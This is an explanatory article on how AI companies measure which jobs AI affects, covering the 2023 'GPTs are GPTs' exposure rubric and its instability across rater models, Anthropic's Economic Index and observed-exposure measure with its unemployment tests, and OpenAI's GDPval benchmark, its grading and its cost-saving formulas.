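# AI companies' own research on which jobs AI affects

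## Scoring tasks for exposure: "GPTs are GPTs"

AI labs, which develop frontier AI models, also publish much of the evidence on how those models may affect jobs. In 2023 OpenAI staff and an outside economist scored the tasks in about a thousand US occupations by how much a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could speed them up. In 2025 Anthropic began recording what people ask its model Claude to do, and later that year OpenAI compared models with working professionals in its GDPval study. The labs started from labour economics, where researchers who study automation often use a task model. This treats a job as a bundle of tasks, because a new technology usually takes over or speeds up some of a worker's tasks and leaves the rest unchanged.

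In the United States, researchers usually take the list of tasks from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. Its entry for acute care nurses, for example, includes setting up ventilators and catheters, and its entry for online merchants includes emailing customers to confirm a sale. Researchers can judge each task separately and add up the results for the occupation.

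The usual measure is exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. It doesn't measure whether the worker gains or loses. Displacement is the narrower and worse outcome, in which workers lose jobs, or employers don't hire them, because AI does the work. Economists also distinguish automation, where AI does a task for a person, from augmentation, where AI works on it with a person. A translator counts as exposed whether they have a model translate a manual and forward the result (automation) or work through a difficult paragraph with the model (augmentation).

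A highly exposed job can grow or shrink. Suppose AI halves the time a translation takes. If clients order as many translations as before, agencies need half the hours. If prices fall and clients order twice as many, agencies need the same hours as before, and if clients order three times as many, agencies have to hire. How demand responds to price therefore matters as much as the technology. An OpenAI economist made this argument in April 2026, Morningstar reported, calling exposure alone "a weak predictor of immediate labor market pressure".

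Exposure scores are weak but still useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure to earlier kinds of AI between 2010 and 2023 and found that employers' demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. In the paper's model, higher average exposure lowers demand for an occupation. Two jobs with the same exposure score can still fare differently, because workers can move their time to unaffected tasks if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks rather than spread across all of them.

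### The rubric

Most of the debate about LLMs and jobs uses one set of exposure scores, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The title is a pun on the paper's argument that generative pre-trained transformers are general-purpose technologies, like printing or the steam engine. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin were at OpenAI (Manning also at OpenResearch, a nonprofit), and Daniel Rock was at the University of Pennsylvania. *Science* published a revised version in 2024. By then Manning had moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to *Knowledge at Wharton*, the magazine of Rock's business school. In the same magazine, Rock described the study's question as whether a model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality.

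The team took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, covering 1,016 occupations, along with 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions that several occupations can share. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and access to OpenAI's most powerful model. That model could take in about 2,000 words of text and knew nothing of the past year unless the user supplied it. Each task then received a label:

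- **E0, no exposure:** the model would not cut the time by half, or quality would suffer. Tasks that need a lot of in-person contact also belong here.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, would cut the time by at least half at equal quality.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** the model alone would not reach that threshold, but a rater could easily imagine software built on top of it that would.

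Equal quality meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Raters gave tasks that depended on images a separate label, which the team merged into E2 for the analysis.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. In their trial labelling, the tasks that met it were mostly those where an LLM, with or without added software, could do the core of the task or nearly all of it. Exposed tasks in this study are therefore rather closer to automation than the neutral definition suggests.

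The worked examples in the raters' instructions show how much judgment the labels required. Repairing faulty products is E0 because it requires manual work. Prescribing antihistamines is E2 because a doctor still has to make the decision. Applying "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology, a task of computer scientists, is E1 on the grounds that a model can learn the theory in training. This last label seems to overstate what a chatbot could do in early 2023.

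The four researchers rated the activities that clearly required physical work, and contractors who had previously reviewed model outputs for OpenAI rated the others, plus a subset of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4 rated every task, using a rubric the team had adjusted slightly to bring its ratings closer to the human ones. Eloundou and colleagues treat the human ratings as their primary results, but later researchers have often used GPT-4's instead. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of exposure and working conditions, uses the GPT-4 ratings and not the human ones.

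### From labels to headlines

The labels produce three scores, which differ only in the weight given to E2. For example, a job might have ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0.

| Score | Formula | The ten-task job | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
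| Zeta | E1 + E2 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The best-known result is that about 80% of US workers are in jobs with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in jobs with at least half. Both figures use beta. The ten-task job has a beta of 0.4, so it counts towards the 80% but not the 19%.

Because beta is a weighted share, the "10% of tasks" threshold is looser than it sounds. A job with two E2 tasks out of ten and no E1 tasks scores 0.1, so its workers count toward the 80%, even though a chatbot alone could not halve the time needed for any of their tasks.

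The share of jobs with at least half their tasks exposed depends heavily on the assumed software. By the human ratings, 3% of workers have over half their tasks exposed to the model alone. If E2 tasks count in full, up to 49% have half or more. The abstract of the *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* reports a similar gap. LLMs with simple interfaces could affect over half the tasks in roughly 1.8% of jobs, and the share rises to just over 46% with current and likely future software. The ten-task job passes the halfway mark only when E2 tasks count in full (alpha is 0.2 and zeta is 0.6), though the work is the same under both measures.

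The pattern across occupations is more reliable than any single percentage. Human raters gave high scores to interpreters, survey researchers and writers. Neither they nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons. Exposure rises with pay, and mostly with the training a job requires. O\*NET sorts occupations into five levels by required training, and the share of workers in jobs with beta above one half rises from zero at the lowest level to 34.5% at the fourth, then falls to about 26% at the highest. Earlier automation had mostly displaced people doing routine work, so the high scores for graduates' jobs were notable.

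### What the authors doubted

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their scoring. Their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and often guessed about other people's jobs. They usually did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to online merchants, who do it on a computer, and to casino cashiers, who handle cash across a counter.

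Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 65.6% of tasks when the comparison used the three labels behind beta. Agreement on alpha was 80.8%, but most of that would be expected by chance, because each side marked about 15% of tasks as E1, and two raters who assigned that many labels at random would agree on roughly three-quarters of tasks. The correlation between the two sets of alpha ratings is only 0.22. GPT-4's labels also changed when the team gave it a slightly different version of the rubric. The two sets of beta labels matched on 76% of tasks, and the average score across occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

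Averaging task scores by occupation improves agreement because much of the disagreement cancels out. This helps somewhat with ranking occupations, but little with counting how many pass a threshold. On zeta, for example, the human raters found 15 occupations fully exposed, while GPT-4 found 86.

The most basic doubt is whether lists of tasks represent jobs well. O\*NET may omit unwritten skills that competent workers use, and some tasks depend on others being done first. "GPTs are GPTs" says its analysis would largely fail if most jobs can't be properly represented this way.

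### Changing the rater

Three years later, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* identifies the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold depending on the model, and agreement between raters fell as low as 57%.

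Yin and colleagues then used the competing scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, a standard method that compares how employment changed in more and less exposed groups, before and after some event, and attributes the gap to exposure. The estimated effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold in size depending on which model had done the rating. The county-level estimate went from a statistically significant negative to a positive that was not significant, so the choice of rater determined whether the analysis found evidence of job losses. Some retellings say that AI exposure predicts employment gains, but an insignificant estimate cannot support that claim.

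Accounts of the range also differ. Northwestern University, where Yin works, gives 14% to 51% as the share of the average job's tasks that are exposed. In a 2026 column for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin gives the same numbers as the share of *occupations* with high exposure. Northwestern's version fits the paper, which reports a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure, since 51 is about 3.6 times 14.

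Progress in AI probably explains part of the rise in scores, since newer models can do more and were trained on text about what newer models can do. GPT-5 rated jobs as about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. But the lowest scores came from Gemini and the highest from Claude, two models of the same generation. Claude's answers expressed confidence that AI could help to manage and supervise people, and it rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed. Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. The two models seem to have interpreted the question differently, so their scores don't estimate the same quantity. The rubric leaves room for this because a rater has to decide what software is "easy to imagine".

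Models agreed much more closely in other studies, which suggests that the problem lies partly in this rubric and not in machine rating itself. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric, about reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), and had three more recent models score 17,951 tasks. Their average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, fourteen models rated exposure with a reliability of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), and the results correlated at 0.73 to 0.77 with the 2023 zeta scores.

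The scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* correlate with beta at above 0.9, but the correlation dropped to around 0.4 when the researchers kept only tasks that had passed a screen to exclude physical work. Some drop is inevitable when the range of tasks narrows, and the set of tasks changed too. Still, much of the correlation between exposure measures seems to come from rating office work as more exposed than physical work such as roofing. It is harder to determine which office jobs are most exposed, which is what someone choosing a career or funding a training scheme needs to know.

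Yin and colleagues recommend that researchers report results from several models. They also object that the method is circular, because it uses AI to measure AI's reach. Using more models will not fix this if they share the same blind spots.

### How the scores travel

The 2023 scores are still widely used, including in outside economists' employment studies. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI company Cohere, traced what happens to the caveats as others use the scores. They mostly criticize the users, since Eloundou and colleagues had stated the limits clearly.

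The scores are limited to what raters thought a model could do in early 2023. Lund and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has grown 26% since then, but the index they use, from the research group Epoch AI, has an arbitrary zero point, so the percentage shows direction better than size. The scores also rely on O\*NET, which describes American jobs, so researchers elsewhere have to translate between occupational systems. A Danish study could keep only the occupations that matched cleanly, and a British one had to assume equivalences. Lund and colleagues also point out that the models in Yin's study disagreed most over supervisors and over jobs that mix mental and physical work, where judgment and relationships matter most and a list of tasks captures the least.

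The slippage they describe, from exposure to automation, is easy to find. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy research group, sorts US employment by "automation potential" using the 2023 ratings, and takes full exposure to mean that AI could perform a job entirely, without significant oversight. Eloundou and colleagues had warned that a high score does not necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks. Tech Brew (2024), covering the *Science* article, described tasks that LLMs could affect as tasks that AI "could perform". Even the Cohere review once describes the scores as an answer to whether GPT-4 can perform economically valuable tasks. The wording matters because AI that saves half a worker's time leads to different policies than AI that replaces the worker.

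Lund and colleagues survey several replacements, including scores that researchers update as models improve, combinations of older measures, and measures of what workers themselves want automated. They cite work on combinations by Frank and colleagues, who found that individual exposure scores correlate weakly and sometimes negatively with one another, and that a weighted combination tracks unemployment risk much better than any single score.

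### Asking for evidence

In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) propose another approach, which keeps the labels but changes what the rater sees. They found that when models labeled tasks with no supporting material, as GPT-4 had done in 2023, changing only the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) changed more than 20% of the labels.

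For each of 18,796 O\*NET tasks, the researchers' software searches about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for related reports of what AI has done. A model then labels the task and explains the label, using the best matches and survey data on the occupation, such as how much of the work is face to face. The researchers use open-weight models, which anyone can download and rerun, so that others can inspect the reasoning. They want published scores to be equally open, based on outside evidence, and regularly rechecked.

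When the model had evidence, fewer than 1.6% of labels changed with sampling temperature. Where the two methods disagreed, both human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based answer in over 72% of cases. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and judges who see a well-sourced rationale beside a label may be responding to the rationale. News reports of AI successes can also be advertising. The new scores are somewhat closer to observed exposure, Anthropic's measure of the tasks people bring to Claude, but this check is only partly independent because Anthropic counts a task only if the 2023 beta scores had already marked it as exposed.

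In November 2026 the same team published a larger version, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, which used seven models and had a less encouraging result. Adding evidence mainly changed the overall level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. The scores differed most from those of 2023 on E2 tasks, which need software nobody has yet built. When E2 tasks get half weight, as in beta, the team's index, adjusted to fit Claude usage, gives a lower number of exposed workers than the 2023 scores do. When they get zero weight, it gives a higher number, since current AI agents can do some of what once needed custom software without it. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle the right weight, because it is a judgment about how much a possibility should count. They ask anyone who publishes an exposure figure to show how it changes under other weights.

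## Recording what people use AI for: Anthropic's Economic Index

Exposure scores depend on what a rater imagines a model could do. An AI lab can also see what people already use its model for, because their requests pass through its computers. Anthropic has published this usage data since February 2025 in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. In 2026, two Anthropic economists combined the data with the 2023 exposure scores to estimate which jobs are most at risk, then tested whether people in those jobs were losing work.

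### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Anthropic samples conversations and has Claude match each one to one of nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks, then classify how the user was working. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes five patterns. In the two that count as automation, the user either hands over a whole task ("translate this document") or hands it over and then sends corrections. In the three that count as augmentation, the user asks Claude to explain something, works on a draft with it, or asks it to check work the user has already done. To protect privacy, Anthropic publishes totals for each task rather than the conversations.

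The user's occupation is usually unknown, so a conversation that Claude matches to a translator's task may come from a translator, a student or a tourist.

### What the reports found

The first report covered conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of them, though those occupations account for about 4% of US employment. Arts and media tasks came next at 10%, then education at 9%. Claude classed 43% of conversations as automation.

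By August 2025, the period covered in the September report, coding was still the most common use, and education had grown to 12%. The share of conversations in which the user simply handed over a task grew more, from 27% to 39%. Appel and colleagues offer two explanations, with different consequences for workers. If better models can now complete more tasks alone, people who do those tasks are at greater risk of being displaced. If users have learned to delegate, the workers who adapt best may see their wages rise. A change in who uses Claude could also produce this trend.

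The September report added data on companies that build Claude into their own software through its application programming interface (API). Automation made up 77% of this traffic, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, the chat service. This is unsurprising, because a program that sends Claude a batch of invoices, for example, has no user present to discuss them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), an outside study that builds its own exposure measure from the same release, gives lower figures of about 70% and 40%.

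The results also depend on which model labels the conversations. Appel and colleagues used a newer version of Claude than the previous report had. When they reran the August data with the older version, automation came to 45% of conversations instead of 49%. Delegation had still clearly risen, but the report's finding that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time was less certain. In data from November 2025, Anthropic found that augmentation was back to just over half of Claude.ai conversations.

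The January 2026 edition added five measures, which Anthropic (2026) produced by asking Claude further questions about each transcript. They cover the skills involved, how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Purpose needs its own measure because matching a conversation to an O\*NET task doesn't show whether it was for work. A student's essay can easily match the same task as an editor's article. In spring 2026, about 35% of chat conversations were personal on weekdays and nearly half at weekends.

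In a later edition, on usage in the spring of 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude, because many now give it long jobs to do alone. Claude rated its own autonomy from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, its tool for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more to Claude Code for the same kind of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

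The same edition reported a survey of about 9,700 users, whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. More than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but Anthropic says it can't fully rule out that AI enthusiasts simply delegate more. It also says the survey does not represent the general population. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

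### Observed exposure

Usage totals show which tasks people bring to Claude, but not how much of any job those tasks make up. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) proposed a measure called observed exposure to fill this gap. It combines O\*NET's lists of tasks, the 2023 beta ratings of which tasks an LLM could speed up, and Claude usage from August and November 2025.

A task counts only if the 2023 ratings mark it as feasible and Claude's work-related traffic includes enough of it. It then receives a weight according to how people use Claude for it, and the weights are averaged over the job by working time:

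*observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × weight)*

The weight is 1 if the use is fully automated, ½ if it is augmentation, and 0 if the task doesn't count. Take an imaginary insurance clerk:

| Task | Share of time | Could an LLM halve the time? | Use of Claude | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims in a database | 40% | Yes | Automated | 1 | 0.40 |
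| Writing to customers | 20% | Yes | Augmentation | ½ | 0.10 |
| Checking policy terms | 15% | Yes | Too little to count | 0 | 0 |
| Inspecting damage | 25% | No | None | 0 | 0 |

An LLM could speed up tasks that take 75% of the clerk's time, but the clerk's observed exposure is 0.50. Of the 0.25 gap, 0.15 comes from a task that people rarely bring to Claude. The other 0.10 comes from counting letters at half weight, though the clerk already writes them with Claude's help.

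In the paper's best-known comparison, computer and mathematical occupations have a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. But even if workers used Claude for all their tasks, always as a collaborator, their observed exposure would be only 50%, so some of the gap comes from the weighting rather than a lack of use.

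Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, mostly because of API traffic, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers score zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Some tasks score zero although AI seems able to do them. Authorizing drug refills, for example, counts as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. They suggest that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks can delay use.

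Massenkoff and McCrory tried other thresholds and weights and found that the ranking of jobs barely changed. This is better evidence for comparisons between jobs than for any particular percentage. They also compared the scores with official US employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, while the 2023 beta scores alone showed no such relationship. The link is slight and is with projected employment, not actual employment. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official forecasts added little to a simple extrapolation of trends.

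The measure starts from the 2023 ratings, so it excludes any tasks that the raters wrongly ruled out. Such tasks accounted for only 3% of Claude usage.

### Are exposed workers losing jobs?

Massenkoff and McCrory then looked for signs that AI had displaced workers in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They chose unemployment as the main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one, whereas a fall in job advertisements for one role may coincide with a rise in those for another.

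Unemployment rose slightly more among workers exposed to AI, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other cutoffs for "exposed" gave flat or negative results. Neither a separate analysis of young workers nor data on unemployment insurance claims showed a clear effect.

The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3%, so the test should have detected a doubling to 6%, which the paper compares to a "Great Recession for white-collar workers". It could have missed a rise from 3% to 3.5%, although that would mean a sixth more people out of work.

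The comparison group is also a weak point. Exposed workers earned 47% more on average before ChatGPT's release, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. The method assumes that unemployment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. A slump in software or a boom in restaurants would break that assumption, and could hide an effect of AI or make one appear where there was none. The pandemic had already caused unemployment in the two groups to diverge, because unexposed workers more often had in-person jobs.

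The only sign of harm was in hiring. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate that was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory describe this result as barely statistically significant and found no such fall among older workers. Because they examined several outcomes, one borderline result could be due to chance, but it matches what outside economists have found in payroll records. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or gone back to college. TechInformed reported that Anthropic at first reversed the labels on the chart of these hiring rates and corrected them three days after publication.

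### One company's users

Claude's users are not a representative sample of the workforce, and people who use other products don't appear in Anthropic's data. If insurance clerks check policy terms with Microsoft's Copilot, that task counts as one done without AI. The API figures also exclude traffic from companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider instead of directly through Anthropic. Massenkoff and McCrory reply that their method can easily include usage data from other sources.

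OpenAI published a similar study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in 2025. Its researchers classified single messages, with the ten preceding messages as context, whereas Anthropic classifies whole conversations. They also sorted messages into 332 broader work activities instead of individual tasks. Like Anthropic's first report, the study left out accounts that employers provide.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares data from both companies and Microsoft with a survey designed to represent US workers. The researchers surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. David Deming, one of the economists, had also worked on OpenAI's study. The table shows the most common activity in each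 source, as a percentage of all AI use.

| Activity | Worker survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written materials | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 |
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

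The Claude data came from an early release, in March 2025, and the survey relied on people's own reports, but the differences are still large. The correlation between the survey and Claude's data was 0.34, and for ChatGPT and Copilot it was about 0.1. Rankings agreed better, with a correlation of 0.57 between the survey and Claude. When Bick and colleagues grouped the activities into nine broad categories, the ChatGPT and Claude data correlated at 0.94, so the two companies' users may differ less than the detailed figures suggest.

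Much of the disagreement seems to come from classification. O\*NET describes much professional work by its purpose, such as preparing a legal document, and treats the editing involved as part of that task. A model given only the text of a chat tends to label the same work "editing". O\*NET lists editing as an activity for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers, so when researchers convert activities into occupations, they attribute everyone's editing to those few occupations.

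Managers were 23% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic takes this to mean that managers use Claude for tasks other than management, which the Index would count under other occupations.

Bick and colleagues conclude that occupational measures built from chat logs, including observed exposure, are probably inaccurate. Observed exposure is partly protected by its threshold, because a task with a huge share of traffic counts no more than one that just qualifies. It can still miss tasks whose conversations Claude has filed under a more generic heading. The same problem affects outside research that uses the Index. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study of wages and employment in 321 occupations by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, is one example.

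Even if every chat were sorted correctly by task, the counts would not show how many workers use AI for each task. The number of chats about a task depends on the task's share of all work, multiplied by how often workers use AI for it and by how many chats each use takes. Suppose report writing is 10% of all work and people use AI for a fifth of it, while debugging is 2% of all work and people use AI for all of it. If each use takes one chat, both tasks produce the same number of chats, even though the rate of AI use is five times as high for debugging.

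The survey can measure adoption directly because it includes people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues found that more than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did so in only one in six, and no single task passed 70%. Clerical workers used it less than exposure scores would predict, possibly because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Two people with the same job title can therefore differ greatly in how much AI affects their work, which a single score for the occupation can't reflect.

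### What happens outside the chat

Pamela Mishkin, a co-author of "GPTs are GPTs" who has since left OpenAI, objects that a chat log can't show whether AI has replaced a worker. A request to translate a contract looks the same whether it comes from a translator who will check the result, an agency that has dismissed its translators, or a shopkeeper who would never have paid for one. Anthropic's automation label means only that the user left the task to Claude. Yet *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025), which measures exposure by shares of Claude queries, defines automation as changes that "directly replace human labor".

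Reassuring interpretations of the logs have the same weakness. Anthropic found that in conversations matched to higher-paid occupations, Claude wrote more text per turn and users took more turns. The company suggests that if people stay involved in the most valuable work, AI is helping them more than displacing them. That may be true of the person typing, but the logs don't record whether their team now needs fewer people.

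To learn that, researchers have to ask employers or examine their staffing. Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026, and in November it reported on interviews at 58 of its business customers. The interviews found few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies may not be typical employers because they have already chosen to use AI, but the result fits the fall in hiring of young workers in the March paper. It also suggests why the unemployment test might find no effect, because a graduate who can't get a first job and stays in college does not count as unemployed.

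## Testing models against professionals: OpenAI's GDPval

Usage data only covers what people have already tried with AI, and businesses may take years to adopt a technology that works. In September 2025 OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test designed to give earlier evidence. Professionals drew tasks from their own jobs, AI models attempted them, and other professionals compared the results with human work. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), which the team used to choose which work to include.

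### How OpenAI chose the work

GDPval covers 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, except in retail, where only four qualified. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks were digital, after weighting by importance, frequency and relevance. GPT-4o labeled each task as digital or physical.

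GDPval applies the label "digital" broadly. Registered nurses score 81%, and rental clerks pass with 64%, partly because GPT-4o classified explaining rental fees and advising customers as digital work, though a clerk may do both in person. GDPval can therefore include an occupation but test only its paperwork, such as a nursing care plan.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished work, called the deliverable. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and based its 2025 scores on them. They cover only 14% of the tasks that O\*NET lists for the 44 occupations, so results for any single occupation are rough.

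One of the public tasks comes from an audio and video technician. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reproduces the brief on its page *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The managers of a five-member touring band need a stage plot, a diagram to send to each venue before the band arrives. The brief explains what each musician plays and needs to hear. The drummer sings and needs a microphone, but listens through a floor speaker instead of an earpiece. The bass player doesn't sing but wants a microphone for talking to the audience, and also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The plot must be a one-page PDF with labelled icons for all the equipment, the front of the stage at the bottom, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

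### How the grading works

Graders from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a professional, and decided which was better. The win-or-tie rate is how often they rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each model's score is based on nearly 2,000 comparisons. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

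The graders could sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Two graders agreed 71% of the time, counting cases where only one called a tie as half an agreement. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is modest. Averaging over many comparisons removes much of the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a bias that graders share, such as a preference for neat slides.

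OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. It did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models rate their own writing more highly. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

GPT-5's deliverables were sometimes usable even when they lost. When other experts reviewed the losing deliverables, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of cases, they preferred GPT-5's version after all. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

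### The scores

A competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, led the first results. It won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons and did especially well on formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was better at following instructions but reached only 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half" of tasks, but they later corrected this to "just under half".

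Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, when two outside evaluators reviewed the test for Epoch AI in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported higher scores.

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | As of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | September 2025 |
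| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 |

All these figures come from OpenAI. Its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives dozens of benchmark scores but none for GDPval, possibly because models already score 85% on it, which leaves little room to show progress.

The latest results come from Artificial Analysis, which runs models on OpenAI's tasks itself. In late November 2026 it ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. The points are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, and here they depend only on a model's results against other models. When Brand and Burnham looked at this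 version of the test in February, Gemini 3 Pro was judging the work, with no human work for comparison. The ratings therefore rank the models but don't measure how often any of them matches a professional.

### A hundred times faster and cheaper?

In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, OpenAI said that frontier models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. OpenAI added that these figures counted only the models' running time and fees, not human oversight, repeated attempts or the effort of fitting the results into a workplace.

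The comparison also does not account for quality. GPT-4o was 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper than a professional, the largest advantages of the four OpenAI models in the cost analysis, but its work was the least likely to be good enough.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the savings when a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task if the result is unsatisfactory:

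*expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H*

M is the model's running time, R is the time for review, H is the time a professional needs without AI, and w is the model's success rate. Suppose a task takes a professional 7 hours, review takes 1 hour, and the model runs almost instantly and succeeds half the time. The expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours, so the speed-up is 7 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.6. The formula for cost is the same, with dollars in place of hours.

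The professional could also let the model try up to *n* times before taking over:

*expected time = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] ÷ w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H*

In the same example, the average falls to 3.25 hours with two attempts and to 2 hours with unlimited attempts. The real tasks left less room for savings, because professionals needed 404 minutes on average and review took 109 minutes.

| Model | Success rate | Speed-up, no review | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, unlimited attempts |
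|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

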